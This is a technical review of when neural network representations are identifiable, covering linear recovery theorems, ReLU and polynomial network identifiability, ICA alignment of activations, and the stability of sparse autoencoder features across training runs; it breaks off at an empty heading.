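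The theorem does not hold for the Laplace distribution, whose log density falls with the sum of the absolute differences between the coordinates of $z$ and $v_c$. If two class vectors have first coordinates of 0.5 and −0.5, the first coordinate of $z$ contributes the same amount to their log ratio whether it is 1 or 3. No class vector has a coordinate above 1, so the labels cannot distinguish these two values. Consistent with this, the score fell as the researchers included more of the distribution's tails.

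Replacing up to 80% of the labels with random ones changed recovery little. Symmetric noise does change the best scores for the classes, contrary to the paper's argument. If an image has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes and half the labels are random, the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, and the log ratio falls from 2.2 to 0.85. The noisy log ratios are no longer linear in $z$, so the theorem does not explain this robustness.

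### Factors that do not affect the labels

The first premise implies that moving along any latent direction changes the probabilities of some classes. If all the class vectors have the same third coordinate, $z_3$ cancels from every log ratio. The embedding can then omit $z_3$ or include any function of it without changing the loss.

Reizinger and colleagues trained networks with 512-dimensional embeddings to recognise object categories in DisLib, a collection of image sets with known factors. They then used linear functions of the embedding to predict other factors, such as position. The table shows correlations between the predicted and true values for some of these factors.

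| Images | Factor | From the pixels | From a simple three-layer network | From a convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (white shapes on black) | Horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| dSprites | Size | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Shapes 3D (rendered scenes) | Object size | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MPI 3D (photographs) | Horizontal position | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| MPI 3D (photographs) | Vertical position | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

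The researchers present these results as support for the theorem, but the theorem does not imply that the embedding retains position. Position in dSprites varies independently of shape, so a classifier could discard it and still recognise every shape. The dataset also has only three shapes, whose probabilities determine at most two dimensions of the embedding. The high correlations must have another cause, perhaps the architecture or the fact that nothing in training makes the network discard position.

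### Linear decoding is weak evidence of recovery

In dSprites, a linear probe on the raw pixels predicts horizontal position with a correlation of 0.92. A shape's horizontal position is the average column of its white pixels, which is a weighted sum of the pixel values if the shape's area is fixed. A linear probe on the last hidden layer can therefore succeed because of how the factor appears in the image, not because of anything the network learned.

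In the experiment on photographs, Reizinger and colleagues used ImageNet-X, in which people marked how photographs depart from what is typical, for example by being darker. They took two networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and fitted a linear classifier for each of 17 such factors. In most cases, accuracy on held-out photographs was significantly above the 50% expected by chance. However, some factors, such as brightness, could also be decoded from the pixels or from untrained networks, so accuracy above chance does not show how much training added. Reizinger and colleagues concede that the marked factors are probably not the true latent variables and describe the results as only some supporting evidence.

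Linear decoding also tests only half of the theorem, because it doesn't check whether the embedding is a linear function of the factors. For example, a linear probe can read $s$ perfectly from an embedding with the coordinates $s$, $s^2$ and $s^3$, although that embedding is not a linear function of $s$. In the simulations, the embedding had as many dimensions as the latent vector, so near-perfect decoding of every latent coordinate implied a relation close to an invertible linear one. A 512-dimensional embedding has room for nonlinear functions of the factors as well. A stronger test would also predict the embedding from the factors and check whether a linear function is enough.

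Even a linear relation between the last hidden layer and a factor would not show that the network uses the factor. Reizinger and colleagues, citing Park and colleagues, write that removing a linearly represented feature along its direction may not remove it from the network's output.

### Factors that are not straight lines

Some factors do not fit the premises because of the shape their values form. The orientation of a flat object is a point on a circle, and a network can encode it as the cosine and sine of the angle. A linear map can then recover the cosine and sine, but not the angle. The DisLib test excludes periodic factors such as this because networks may map them to curved surfaces.

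Orientation in three dimensions is harder. We can describe each orientation by a point on a sphere in four dimensions, but opposite points give the same orientation, so the function from the sphere to images is not injective. Reizinger and colleagues say their assumption does not cover object pose, but that recovery seems to work despite some violations of the assumptions. Their simulations support this in the Gaussian row, but much less in the Laplace row.

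### Next-token prediction over discrete concepts

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) assumes a discrete data model, because text is made of tokens and many of the concepts behind it, such as topic or language, are categories. A list of hidden concepts $c$, which may be causally linked in any way, generates both the text so far $x$ and the next token $y$. Given the concepts, $x$ and $y$ are independent. The model does not assume that the text determines the concepts, because an author's intent, for example, may not show in the words.

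The result concerns the probabilities of the concepts. Let $\ell(x)$ be the vector with the entry $\ln p(c \mid x)$ for every possible combination of concept values. Liu and colleagues claim that

$$f(x) \approx A\,\ell(x) + b ,$$

where $A$ is a fixed matrix and $b$ a fixed vector. Their proof starts with Bayes' theorem, which gives $p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid c)\,p(c \mid x)/p(c \mid x, y)$ for every $c$. Taking logs and averaging over the concepts that are likely given the token $y$ yields

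$$\ln p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid y)\ln p(c \mid x) + \sum_c p(c \mid y)\ln p(y \mid c) - \sum_c p(c \mid y)\ln p(c \mid x, y).$$

Subtracting the same equation for another token then removes the normalising sum on the network's side, as in the retraining theorem. On the data's side, the first term is linear in $\ell(x)$ and the second does not depend on the text. With enough varied tokens, one can solve for $f(x)$.

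The third term is a problem because it depends on the text and is not linear in $\ell(x)$. To make it negligible, Liu and colleagues assume that the text and next token together almost determine the concepts, leaving only a small probability $\epsilon$ for all other combinations. They also assume that the log-probabilities of the concepts, given the text and a token, hardly change from one token to another. Finally, they assume that the total variation distance (the largest difference in any event's probability) between the distributions $p(c \mid y)$ for different tokens shrinks faster than $1/|\ln\epsilon|$ as $\epsilon$ approaches 0.

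The last condition looks implausible for many tokens. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, $1/|\ln\epsilon|$ is about 0.22, but if a text is 95% likely to be French given the token "le" and 2% likely given "the", the distance between the two tokens is at least 0.93. The condition also shrinks the part of the equation that carries the information, since the entries of $A$ are built from the same differences between tokens. The proof shows that the third term becomes small, but not that it becomes small relative to the first. Liu and colleagues argue that each token depends on few concepts, so the distributions should not differ dramatically, but they concede that the condition is hard to verify and may be replaceable.

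They also claim that the relation is exact when $\epsilon = 0$. In that case every combination except one has probability zero given $x$ and $y$, so the third term contains the logarithm of zero unless the token alone determines the concepts. The proof drops the combinations with probability zero, so it does not establish the exact result.

Even where the approximation holds, the embedding compresses $\ell(x)$ heavily. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, while a language model's embedding may have 4,096 dimensions. The matrix $A$ then has no inverse. A linear probe can isolate one concept only if that concept's direction in the embedding is not a linear combination of the other concepts' directions.

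If these conditions hold, the result would explain why two texts that differ in one yes-or-no concept have embeddings that differ along a fixed direction, as with "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". Adding this direction to an embedding, which researchers call steering, amounts to changing the log-probability of the concept. Jiang and colleagues (2024) instead derived linear concepts from the behaviour of gradient descent, the usual training algorithm.

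### Tests on language models

In simulations with binary concepts, linear classifiers recovered the concepts from the embeddings more accurately as the number of observed variables grew and the data determined the concepts more fully. For real language models, nobody knows the full list of concepts, so Liu and colleagues tested consequences of the theorem. For each of 27 yes-or-no concepts, they trained a linear classifier and computed the direction between the embeddings of a pair of inputs that differ in that concept. The direction for a concept should align with that concept's classifier and not with the others. The resulting 27-by-27 table of dot products was close to the identity matrix for models from the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek families.

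However, much of this pattern would appear without the theorem. The classifiers learned from the same pairs that supplied the directions, so the two should align. In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the other entries should be small. The test is consistent with linear concepts but provides little evidence that the concepts generated the text.

### From linear recovery to sparse features

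Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, combine linear recovery with the theory of sparse codes. They start from superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In one demonstration, adding a vision network's representations of an elephant and a pink ball gave a result close to its representation of an image with both. Across ten such examples, the effect was statistically significant in the network's representations but not in the pixels.

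Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues argue in three steps, which they kept in the published version, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026).

| Step | What theorems establish | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The representation is linear in the latent factors | True under the premises of Reizinger and colleagues, with as many neurons as factors | It is also true for sparse factors that outnumber the neurons |
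| Sparse coding recovers the factors | Unique recovery if the factors are sparse enough and the directions are suitable | The network's directions are suitable, and the algorithm finds the right dictionary |
| The recovered factors make sense to people | Nothing | True factors are more interpretable than mixtures of them |

The first two steps use different data models. The theorem about classifiers assumes dense latent vectors on a sphere, with one neuron for each latent dimension, whereas sparse coding is needed only when there are more factors than neurons. Klindt and colleagues point out this mismatch. It matters because the proof uses the fact that any continuous function from a whole sphere into fewer dimensions sends at least two points to the same place. Also, if the true log ratios depend on more independent directions than the network has neurons, the network cannot match the true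 probabilities, so it never reaches the optimum that the proof requires.

The algebra still works if the log ratios depend on only a few combinations of many factors. Suppose there are three factors and three classes, with

$$\ln\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(c \mid x)} = z_1 + z_3, \qquad \ln\frac{p(b \mid x)}{p(c \mid x)} = z_2 + z_3 .$$

A network with two neurons can match these probabilities, and its embedding must be an invertible linear function of $(z_1 + z_3,\ z_2 + z_3)$. Up to this linear map, the factors have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). These are the three atoms in the plane from the sparse coding example, so the factors can be recovered if only one is active at a time. However, the labels determine the directions. If two factors change all the log ratios in the same proportion, such as two details that each indicate a cat, their directions are parallel and no sparse code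 can separate them. A factor that has no effect on the labels may have no direction.

The first step also causes a problem for the second. An invertible linear map keeps independent directions independent, so exact sparse codes stay unique, but it can bring directions so close together that a little noise makes them hard to tell apart.

Klindt and colleagues rely on the same kind of bound for a known linear map as for random dictionaries. With a million factors and 100 active at once, the number of neurons must exceed $100\ln(10{,}000)$, or about 921, times an unspecified constant. In a network the map is unknown, so one must also learn it, which has stricter requirements. Experiments by Liu and colleagues give a rough idea of how hard this is in practice. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the last hidden layers of Pythia models and looked for the feature that best matched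 each of 27 concepts. For all four kinds, the average correlation between these features and a linear probe's estimates of the concepts was below 0.8.

The third step evaluates the recovered factors without comparing them to the true ones, which nobody can observe. Klindt and colleagues propose scoring features by how well people understand them, on the assumption that a mixture of two true factors is always harder to understand than either factor. One method asks people to pick the odd word out of a list of words that activate a feature. They note that the answer can depend on context. Among "apple", "orange" and "android", the odd one out is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. A true factor could also make no sense to people, and it would then score poorly even if the model had recovered it correctly.

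## Earlier layers of a network

The softmax theorem assumes that the scores are linear in the activation, which is true only of the last hidden layer. An earlier layer's activation goes through more nonlinear steps before the scores are computed, so the proof does not apply to it.

Let $f(x)$ be the activation of an earlier layer and $g$ the rest of the network, so that the output is $g(f(x))$. For any invertible map $m$,

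$$g(f(x)) = (g \circ m^{-1})\big(m(f(x))\big).$$

A second network gives the same output for every input if its earlier layer computes $m(f(x))$ and its later layers begin by undoing $m$. If both parts of a network could compute any function, we could therefore learn from the outputs only which inputs must have different activations.

Real architectures cannot compute every function in a single layer. In a fully connected ReLU network, each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a vector of biases to get $z$, and replaces the negative entries of $z$ with zero. Suppose $m$ is multiplication by an invertible matrix $M$. The next layer can undo $m$ by replacing its weight matrix $W$ with $WM^{-1}$. But the earlier layer must produce $M\max(0, z)$ in one step, and it generally can only if $M$ reorders the neurons and multiplies them by positive numbers.

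This protection is weaker in transformers, the architecture of most language models. Each transformer block reads from and adds to a shared vector through matrices, and adjusting these matrices can cancel a rotation of that vector, except for the effects of normalisation steps.

### When the outputs determine the weights

If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by $\lambda > 0$ and divide its outgoing weights by $\lambda$, the neuron's activation is multiplied by $\lambda$ but the network computes the same function. Reordering the neurons in a layer does not change the function either. If these are the only changes to the weights that preserve the function, then the function determines every neuron's activation up to order and a positive scale. The softmax theorem gives less for the last hidden layer, because it does not determine individual coordinates.

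The function computed by a ReLU network has a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off, so it contains information about the weights. A first-layer neuron switches where $w^\top x + b = 0$. This flat boundary determines $w$ and $b$ up to a common factor, and the change in slope across it depends on the outgoing weights. The boundaries of deeper neurons bend where they cross those of earlier neurons. Rolnick and Kording used this geometry in 2020 to reconstruct a network's weights from its function.

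A boundary alone does not show on which side the neuron is active. For a single input $x$,

$$\max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1) = 1 + \max(0, -x) - \max(0, 1-x),$$

so a network whose first neuron is active for positive $x$ computes the same function as one whose first neuron is active for negative $x$. With one hidden layer, this requires an exact cancellation between weights. Petzka and colleagues showed in 2020 that such networks are identifiable for generic parameters.

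In deeper layers, the exceptions occupy a set of parameters with positive measure. The inputs to a second ReLU layer are never negative, so a neuron with positive weights and a positive bias is always active and acts as a linear function. If a layer has two such neurons, we can mix their activations with any matrix close enough to the identity to keep their weights and biases positive. The next layer can undo the mixing, so the inserted map fits within the architecture. If all signs are random, the chance that a neuron is always active for this reason is one in eight with two inputs and about one in two million with 20.

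Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable parameters. The "most" in the title refers to architectures. The open set has positive measure, but the theorem does not establish what share of the parameters it contains.

Their theorem also gives the dimension of the set of functions that an architecture can compute. For example, a network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten neurons and one output has 231 weights and biases. Each of the 20 hidden neurons can be rescaled without changing the function, so the dimension is 231 − 20 = 211. Grillo and Montúfar also show that removing redundant neurons does not guarantee identifiability. They construct an open set of parameters that are not identifiable even though no smaller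 version of the network could compute the same function.

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, study networks with two hidden layers. A first-layer boundary can be undetectable from the output if every second-layer neuron is inactive all along it. For generic parameters, if at least one second-layer neuron is active somewhere on the boundary, every network of the same architecture that computes the same function has this boundary too. For networks with a bottleneck, they describe all the generic parameter settings that compute a given function and give a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two settings compute the same function. They also construct networks in which every two consecutive layers are identifiable on their own but the whole network is not.

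Polynomial networks, which replace the ReLU with a polynomial, allow more complete results. If each neuron squares its input and there is one output, the rotation problem from factor analysis returns:

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 = \left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 .$$

With several outputs, the coefficients form a three-way array that is a sum of one product term per neuron, like the probability tables in Kruskal's theorem. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, use theorems of this type for networks whose neurons raise their input to the power $r$. With $d_0$ inputs, $d_1$ hidden neurons and $d_2$ outputs, one hidden layer is identifiable for all parameters outside a set of measure zero if

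$$r \ge \frac{2d_1 - \min(d_1, d_2)}{\min(d_0, d_1) - 1}.$$

If the input, hidden and output layers each have 10 neurons, squaring is enough. With one output instead of 10, the power must be at least 3. With 100 hidden neurons between 10 inputs and 10 outputs, it must be at least 22.

They then show that a deep network without biases is identifiable if each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable, even when the pair's number of inputs is reduced to the smallest width up to that point in the network. This inference from pairs of layers to the whole network fails for ReLU networks. However, for deep networks "identifiable" here means that only finitely many different parameter settings compute the function, so a neuron could still have one of several meanings.

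Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, consider generic polynomials instead of single powers. They settle the cases of one hidden layer and of deep networks in which the polynomial's degree grows from layer to layer. The general case depends on an unproved conjecture.

| Network | Parameters covered | What the function determines |
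|---|---|---|
| ReLU, one hidden layer | All but a set of measure zero | The weights, up to order and positive scale |
| ReLU, any depth, all input and hidden widths at least 2 | An open set of unknown size | The weights, up to order and positive scale |
| ReLU, two hidden layers with a bottleneck | All but a set of measure zero | A known set of alternatives, which may be infinite |
| Powers, any depth, widths that never increase, under mild conditions | All but a set of measure zero | Finitely many alternatives, up to order and scale |
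| Generic polynomials with degrees that grow by layer, no biases | All | A known set of alternatives |

### Why exact equality is a strong premise

These theorems require two networks of the same architecture to compute the same function at every input, but training constrains a network only on inputs like those in the data. A neuron with a large positive bias may be active for every image in a data set. Linear mixtures of two such neurons can replace them without changing the output for any of those images, although the output would differ on other inputs, where the neurons' kinks lie.

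Retrained networks also differ in their outputs on the data, and a small difference in outputs allows a large difference in activations. For inputs between −10 and 10, the one-neuron networks $0.001\max(0, x)$ and $0.001\max(0, x-5)$ differ by at most 0.005, but the neuron is active on half of this range in the first network and a quarter in the second. Gegenfurtner and colleagues cite earlier work on inverse stability, the question of whether ReLU networks that compute similar functions must have similar weights.

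### Near-identifiability from distances

Nelson and colleagues make no assumptions about the weights. They compare two networks, $(f, g)$ and $(f', g')$, whose outputs need to agree only on the data. They assume that the later layers, $g$ and $g'$, hardly distort distances. Each must be smooth, one-to-one and locally bi-Lipschitz with constant $1+L$, so that it changes the length of a short step by at most that factor. In both networks, the activations must also fill a convex, bounded region.

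1. Since $g'$ is one-to-one, $f'(x) = T(f(x))$ with $T = g'^{-1} \circ g$. This $T$ is the inserted map.
2. Both $g$ and the inverse of $g'$ change short lengths by a factor of at most $1+L$, so $T$ changes them by a factor of at most $(1+L)^2$.
3. In a convex region, the straight line between two activations stays inside the region, so the same limit holds for long distances.
4. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between two activations. Then $T$ changes no distance by more than $(2L + L^2)\Delta$.
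5. By a theorem of Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä (2001), a map that changes distances this little is close to a rigid motion, which is a rotation or reflection followed by a shift.

The two networks' activations therefore agree up to a rigid motion and an error of at most

$$\epsilon = c_D\sqrt{2L+L^2}\;\Delta ,$$

where $c_D$ depends only on the number $D$ of activation coordinates. In three dimensions, $c_3$ is about 18.8.

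| $L$ | $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$ | Largest error allowed in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.142 | $2.7\,\Delta$ |
| 0.1 | 0.458 | $8.6\,\Delta$ |
| 0.37 | 0.936 | $17.6\,\Delta$ |

None of these bounds is informative, because shifting one set of activations until a single point coincides with its counterpart already keeps every error below $2\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the larger of the two networks' diameters. In three dimensions, $L$ must be less than about 0.0014 for the bound to fall below $\Delta$, and less than about 0.000014 for it to fall below a tenth of $\Delta$. The constant $c_D$ does not shrink in higher dimensions, and real layers have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

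The value $L = 0.37$ is a mild case. A LeakyReLU multiplies negative entries by a number called the leak instead of replacing them with zero. Three such layers with a leak of 0.9 and orthogonal weight matrices can shrink a short step to $0.9^3 = 0.729$ of its length, which gives $1 + L = 1/0.729 \approx 1.37$. An ordinary ReLU has a leak of 0 and can send different activations to the same output, so a finite $L$ may not exist. The theorem still shows that the ambiguity vanishes as $L$ approaches zero, and actual errors may be far below the worst-case bound.

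The theorem requires the outputs to be equal, not just equivalent. Masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, meet this requirement if training reaches the optimum. They minimise the squared error, so each input has a unique best prediction, the average of the possible images. They do not need to reconstruct the image perfectly.

Nelson and colleagues also apply the theorem to classifiers and language models, treating the last hidden layer as the output of $g$. But the softmax theorem determines that layer only up to an invertible linear map $A$, so the inserted map is $g'^{-1} \circ A \circ g$. If $A$ stretches one direction tenfold, the inserted map can too, however close $g$ and $g'$ are to isometries. For these networks, the conclusion should therefore be that representations agree up to a linear map, with an error that also depends on $A$.

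Language models pose another difficulty because attention combines information from several positions in a text. The last activation at one position therefore depends on earlier activations at other positions too. To apply the theorem, one would have to treat the activations at all positions as a single long vector.

### Choosing axes with ICA

If activations are determined only up to a rigid motion, their individual coordinates still have no meaning. Nelson and colleagues propose removing the rigid motion with linear ICA. They whiten the activations, then rotate them to make the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. If two networks' activations agree up to a linear map and an error $\epsilon$, their ICA coordinates agree up to order, sign, and an error of $K\epsilon + K'\epsilon^2$.

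The proof assumes that the ICA objective has a clear optimum, unique up to order and sign, so ICA finds matching axes in both networks. It does not assume that the activations are mixtures of independent sources, so the axes can be reproducible without corresponding to anything in the data.

The constants in the proof's error bound can be large. Whitening stretches directions in which the activations vary little, along with any errors there. If activations have length at most 1 and the least variable direction has a variance of 0.01, whitening alone increases the bound about a thousandfold. The constants also grow as the optimum becomes flatter, which happens when the activations are nearly Gaussian.

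### Retraining experiments

Nelson and colleagues first trained pairs of autoencoders with two latent coordinates on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The decoders had three LeakyReLU layers with orthogonal weight matrices. The team used six leak values from 0 to 1 with ten random seeds each, and dropped 11 of the 60 runs for poor reconstruction. They estimated $L$ from the decoders and measured the average error after the best rigid alignment of each pair's latent spaces.

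The error fell towards zero as $L$ did, even though reconstruction became worse. The pattern was similar with a separate autoencoder for each digit. These results agree with the direction the theorem predicts, but they don't test the size of the bound, because the fitted curve had a free slope and intercept. The endpoint was also predictable, since a leak of 1 makes the networks linear.

They then compared pairs of published models. The table gives the average error after the best alignment of each kind, as a fraction of the largest distance between two activations. "Reordering" also allows sign changes, and "rigid" also allows one overall change of scale.

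| Pair of models | Layer compared | Reordering | Rigid | Linear | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs of Pythia-160M, a language model | Last hidden layer | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| MAE-timm and MAE-original, masked autoencoders | Average over image patches | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| CheXpert-small and CheXpert-base, masked autoencoders | Average over image patches | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
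| Two runs of ResNet-18, an image classifier | Last hidden layer | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

The names of the two pairs of masked autoencoders come from a secondary summary of the paper by Nelson and colleagues. The names are consistent with the paper's remark that the models in one pair differ in size.

The comparison for Pythia and ResNet uses the last hidden layer, which the softmax theorem already covers. Only the masked autoencoders have a nonlinear decoder after the compared layer, so the experiment provides no evidence about the earlier layers of language models or classifiers.

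The results also do not follow the theory closely. The theory predicts a rigid relation for the autoencoders, but a linear map has only a third to a half of the error of a rigid one. For Pythia, where the theory predicts a linear relation, the linear map reduces the error only from 0.150 to 0.131. Nelson and colleagues regard the remaining error as small, but they measured it on data from the models' training sets and gave no baseline, such as the error from predicting the average activation for every input. The error is a fraction of the largest distance, which a few unusual inputs can make much greater than the typical one, so 0.131 may still be a large error.

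ICA, applied to each network separately, closes 25% of the gap between reordering and rigid alignment for Pythia, 59% and 38% for the autoencoders, and 40% for ResNet. Most of Pythia's mismatch between individual coordinates therefore remains.

### Does ICA find meaningful axes?

Matching the factors behind the data requires more. In the disentanglement experiments described earlier, autoencoders with ICA had higher average modularity than the specialised methods in the main comparison. In the full results, the quantised-latent autoencoder (QLAE), which restricts each latent coordinate to a small set of values, had higher modularity than autoencoders with ICA on all four image sets.

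| Images | Autoencoder | Autoencoder with ICA | QLAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (simple rendered scenes) | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D (photographs of a robotics setup) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D (rendered living room) | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D (rendered kitchen) | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The difference on Falcor3D is smaller than the ICA result's standard error of 0.09. The large gain from ICA on three sets suggests that the autoencoders encoded the factors along the wrong axes. ICA made almost no difference on the photographs. The experiments also depart from the theory, because the autoencoders had twice as many latent coordinates as there were factors. Some coordinates were inactive, so Nelson and colleagues skipped whitening, which the theorem depends on.

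In another experiment, they applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. The task was to predict whether researchers had disrupted a particular gene in the cells. Differences between experimental batches can obscure the effect of the disruption, so they tested the classifiers on plates of cells not used for training.

The performance measure was the probability that a classifier ranks a random disrupted sample above a random control. Its average over six genes was 0.69 for the original activations, 0.72 after whitening, and 0.73 after whitening and ICA. Whitening followed by a random rotation gave 0.70. The classifiers were sets of decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time, so the choice of axes affects how well they work.

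ICA therefore found more useful axes than a random rotation, though its gain over whitening alone was small. It also concentrated more of the information about the gene in a few coordinates. Neither result shows that these coordinates are the biological factors, which nobody observed, or that a retrained model would yield the same coordinates.

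## Sparse autoencoders on network activations

ICA finds at most as many axes as a layer has coordinates, but many researchers think layers represent far more features than that. One reason is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which features have overlapping directions. Dorrell traces the idea to work by Arora and colleagues in 2018 and Elhage and colleagues in 2022.

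Features with overlapping directions interfere with one another. Suppose a layer has 768 coordinates and its features have random directions of length 1. The cosine between two such directions is typically about 0.036 in size. If one feature is active at strength 1, reading a different, inactive feature with a dot product gives an error of about 0.036. The typical error grows to about 0.23 with 40 active features and 0.72 with 400, so superposition works only if few features are active at once. Under this hypothesis, each activation is a sum of a few atoms from an overcomplete dictionary, as in sparse coding.

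### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a dictionary from a layer's activations. For an activation $x$, it computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = Dz + b .$$

The encoder matrix $W$ has one row per atom, so one multiplication gives every atom a score. The function $\sigma$ then sets most scores to zero. In a TopK autoencoder it keeps only the $k$ largest. In a ReLU autoencoder it sets negative scores to zero, and a penalty on the sum of the remaining scores pushes most of the others to zero during training. The columns of $D$ are the atoms, $b$ is a learned shift, and training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat x$. Researchers usually fix the length of each atom at 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without making the codes sparser, by shrinking the codes and lengthening the atoms.

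Classical dictionary learning searches for the best code for each data point separately. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with one matrix multiplication, so it can process billions of tokens. Researchers read the texts that activate an atom, label the atom, and sometimes strengthen or remove it to change the model's behaviour. This work is of limited use if another training run would have produced different atoms.

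### The uniqueness conditions at a real size

In a typical small setting, Nelson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 4,096 atoms and $k = 40$ on a 768-dimensional layer of Pythia-160M. A generic dictionary of this size has a spark of 769, and 40-sparse codes are unique whenever the spark exceeds 80, so any difficulty in identifying the codes does not come from a failure of exact uniqueness.

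Coherence gives a weaker guarantee. The lowest possible coherence for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions is about 0.033, which guarantees unique codes only up to $k = 15$.

For a typical set of 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the restricted isometry constant $\delta$ is about 0.75, so two codes that both reproduce an activation to within $\eta$ differ by at most about $4\eta$. On Pythia, the squared reconstruction errors were between 0.148 and 0.179 for activations scaled to length 1, so $\eta$ is about 0.4 and the bound allows a difference of about 1.6. Two unrelated codes of length 1 are only about 1.4 apart, so the bound does not rule out even unrelated codes.

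The theorems guarantee that the dictionary can be learned only with far more data than anyone has. There are about $3 \times 10^{96}$ ways to choose 40 atoms out of 4,096. Even the theorem by Garfinkle and Hillar that needs only a few supports requires about $5 \times 10^{101}$ data points, while Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million. The theorems' requirements are sufficient but probably far more than necessary. On 40-sparse synthetic data, one of Nelson and colleagues' autoencoders recovered almost identical dictionaries in every run from about 82 million data points. For real networks, it therefore remains uncertain whether the activations are close enough to sparse sums and whether training finds the best dictionary.

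### Retraining with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 atoms each on the same activations of Pythia-160M. The autoencoders saw the data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Since the order of the atoms is arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose paired each atom with one in the other dictionary so that the average cosine was as high as possible, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7.

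By this definition, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their atoms. Autoencoders with 131,072 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The threshold is fairly loose, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. The cosines formed two clusters, with most atoms either closely matched or hardly matched.

They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. About 35% of the atoms in an average run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero.

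Overlap between runs fell with a larger dictionary or a larger $k$, and rose with longer training. ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK autoencoders. These effects partly explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU autoencoders, found that runs shared over 90% of their atoms.

Balagansky and colleagues matched atoms across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 models. However, the team that trained the autoencoders told Paulo and Belrose that every one had started from the same random seed, which may explain the matches.

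Atoms that appear in only one run can still be easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose generated a description of each atom and scored how well the description predicted which texts activate the atom. Atoms found in more runs had higher scores on average, but many found in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The atom matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. A good description therefore does not show that another run would find the same atom.

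Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, acknowledge the problem but argue that researchers can achieve consistency and should measure it routinely. They measure it by the average absolute cosine between matched decoder atoms. TopK autoencoders on language model activations reached about 0.80, and pairs of atoms with higher cosines tended to have descriptions closer in meaning.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the average similarity can be high even when a large minority of atoms have no match. For example, if 70% of atoms match with a cosine of 0.97 and the other 30% have a cosine of 0.4, the average is 0.80. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match.

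The studies disagree about which architecture is more stable. Song and colleagues generated synthetic data from 16 random atoms in eight dimensions, with three active in each sample. The average cosine similarity with the true atoms was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for ReLU, but they gave the TopK autoencoder the true value of $k$, which nobody knows for a real network. Their 50,000 data points were enough, by the theorem on random codes, to make the true dictionary the only exact fit. The poor ReLU result must therefore come from the training objective or the encoder, not from ambiguity in the data.

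### What one multiplication cannot do

Song and colleagues explain the success of TopK autoencoders with Hillar and Sommer's theorem, which applies if there is enough data, the reconstruction is perfect and the spark exceeds $2k$. They argue that training also favours a large enough spark, because it pushes the encoder to recover a code $z$ from its reconstruction. If it does so for all $k$-sparse codes, no two of them can have the same reconstruction.

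A sparse autoencoder with the usual encoder cannot perfectly reconstruct all sparse sums of its atoms, even if it has learned the true dictionary. Given the input $Dz + b$, the encoder computes the scores $WDz$. For these scores to equal the active entries of every $k$-sparse code $z$, with $k \ge 2$, $WD$ must be the identity matrix, which here has rank 4,096. But $WD$ has rank at most 768, because the activations have only 768 dimensions.

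The problem is already large at $k = 40$. Suppose that 40 random atoms are active with strength 1 and that the encoder scores each atom by its dot product with $x$. Interference raises the highest score among the 4,056 inactive atoms to about 0.8 and reduces the lowest score among the active ones to about 0.5, so the 40 largest scores will usually include some wrong atoms. Classical methods avoid many of these errors by subtracting the atoms they have already found before looking for the next one.

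### Stable atoms and stable codes

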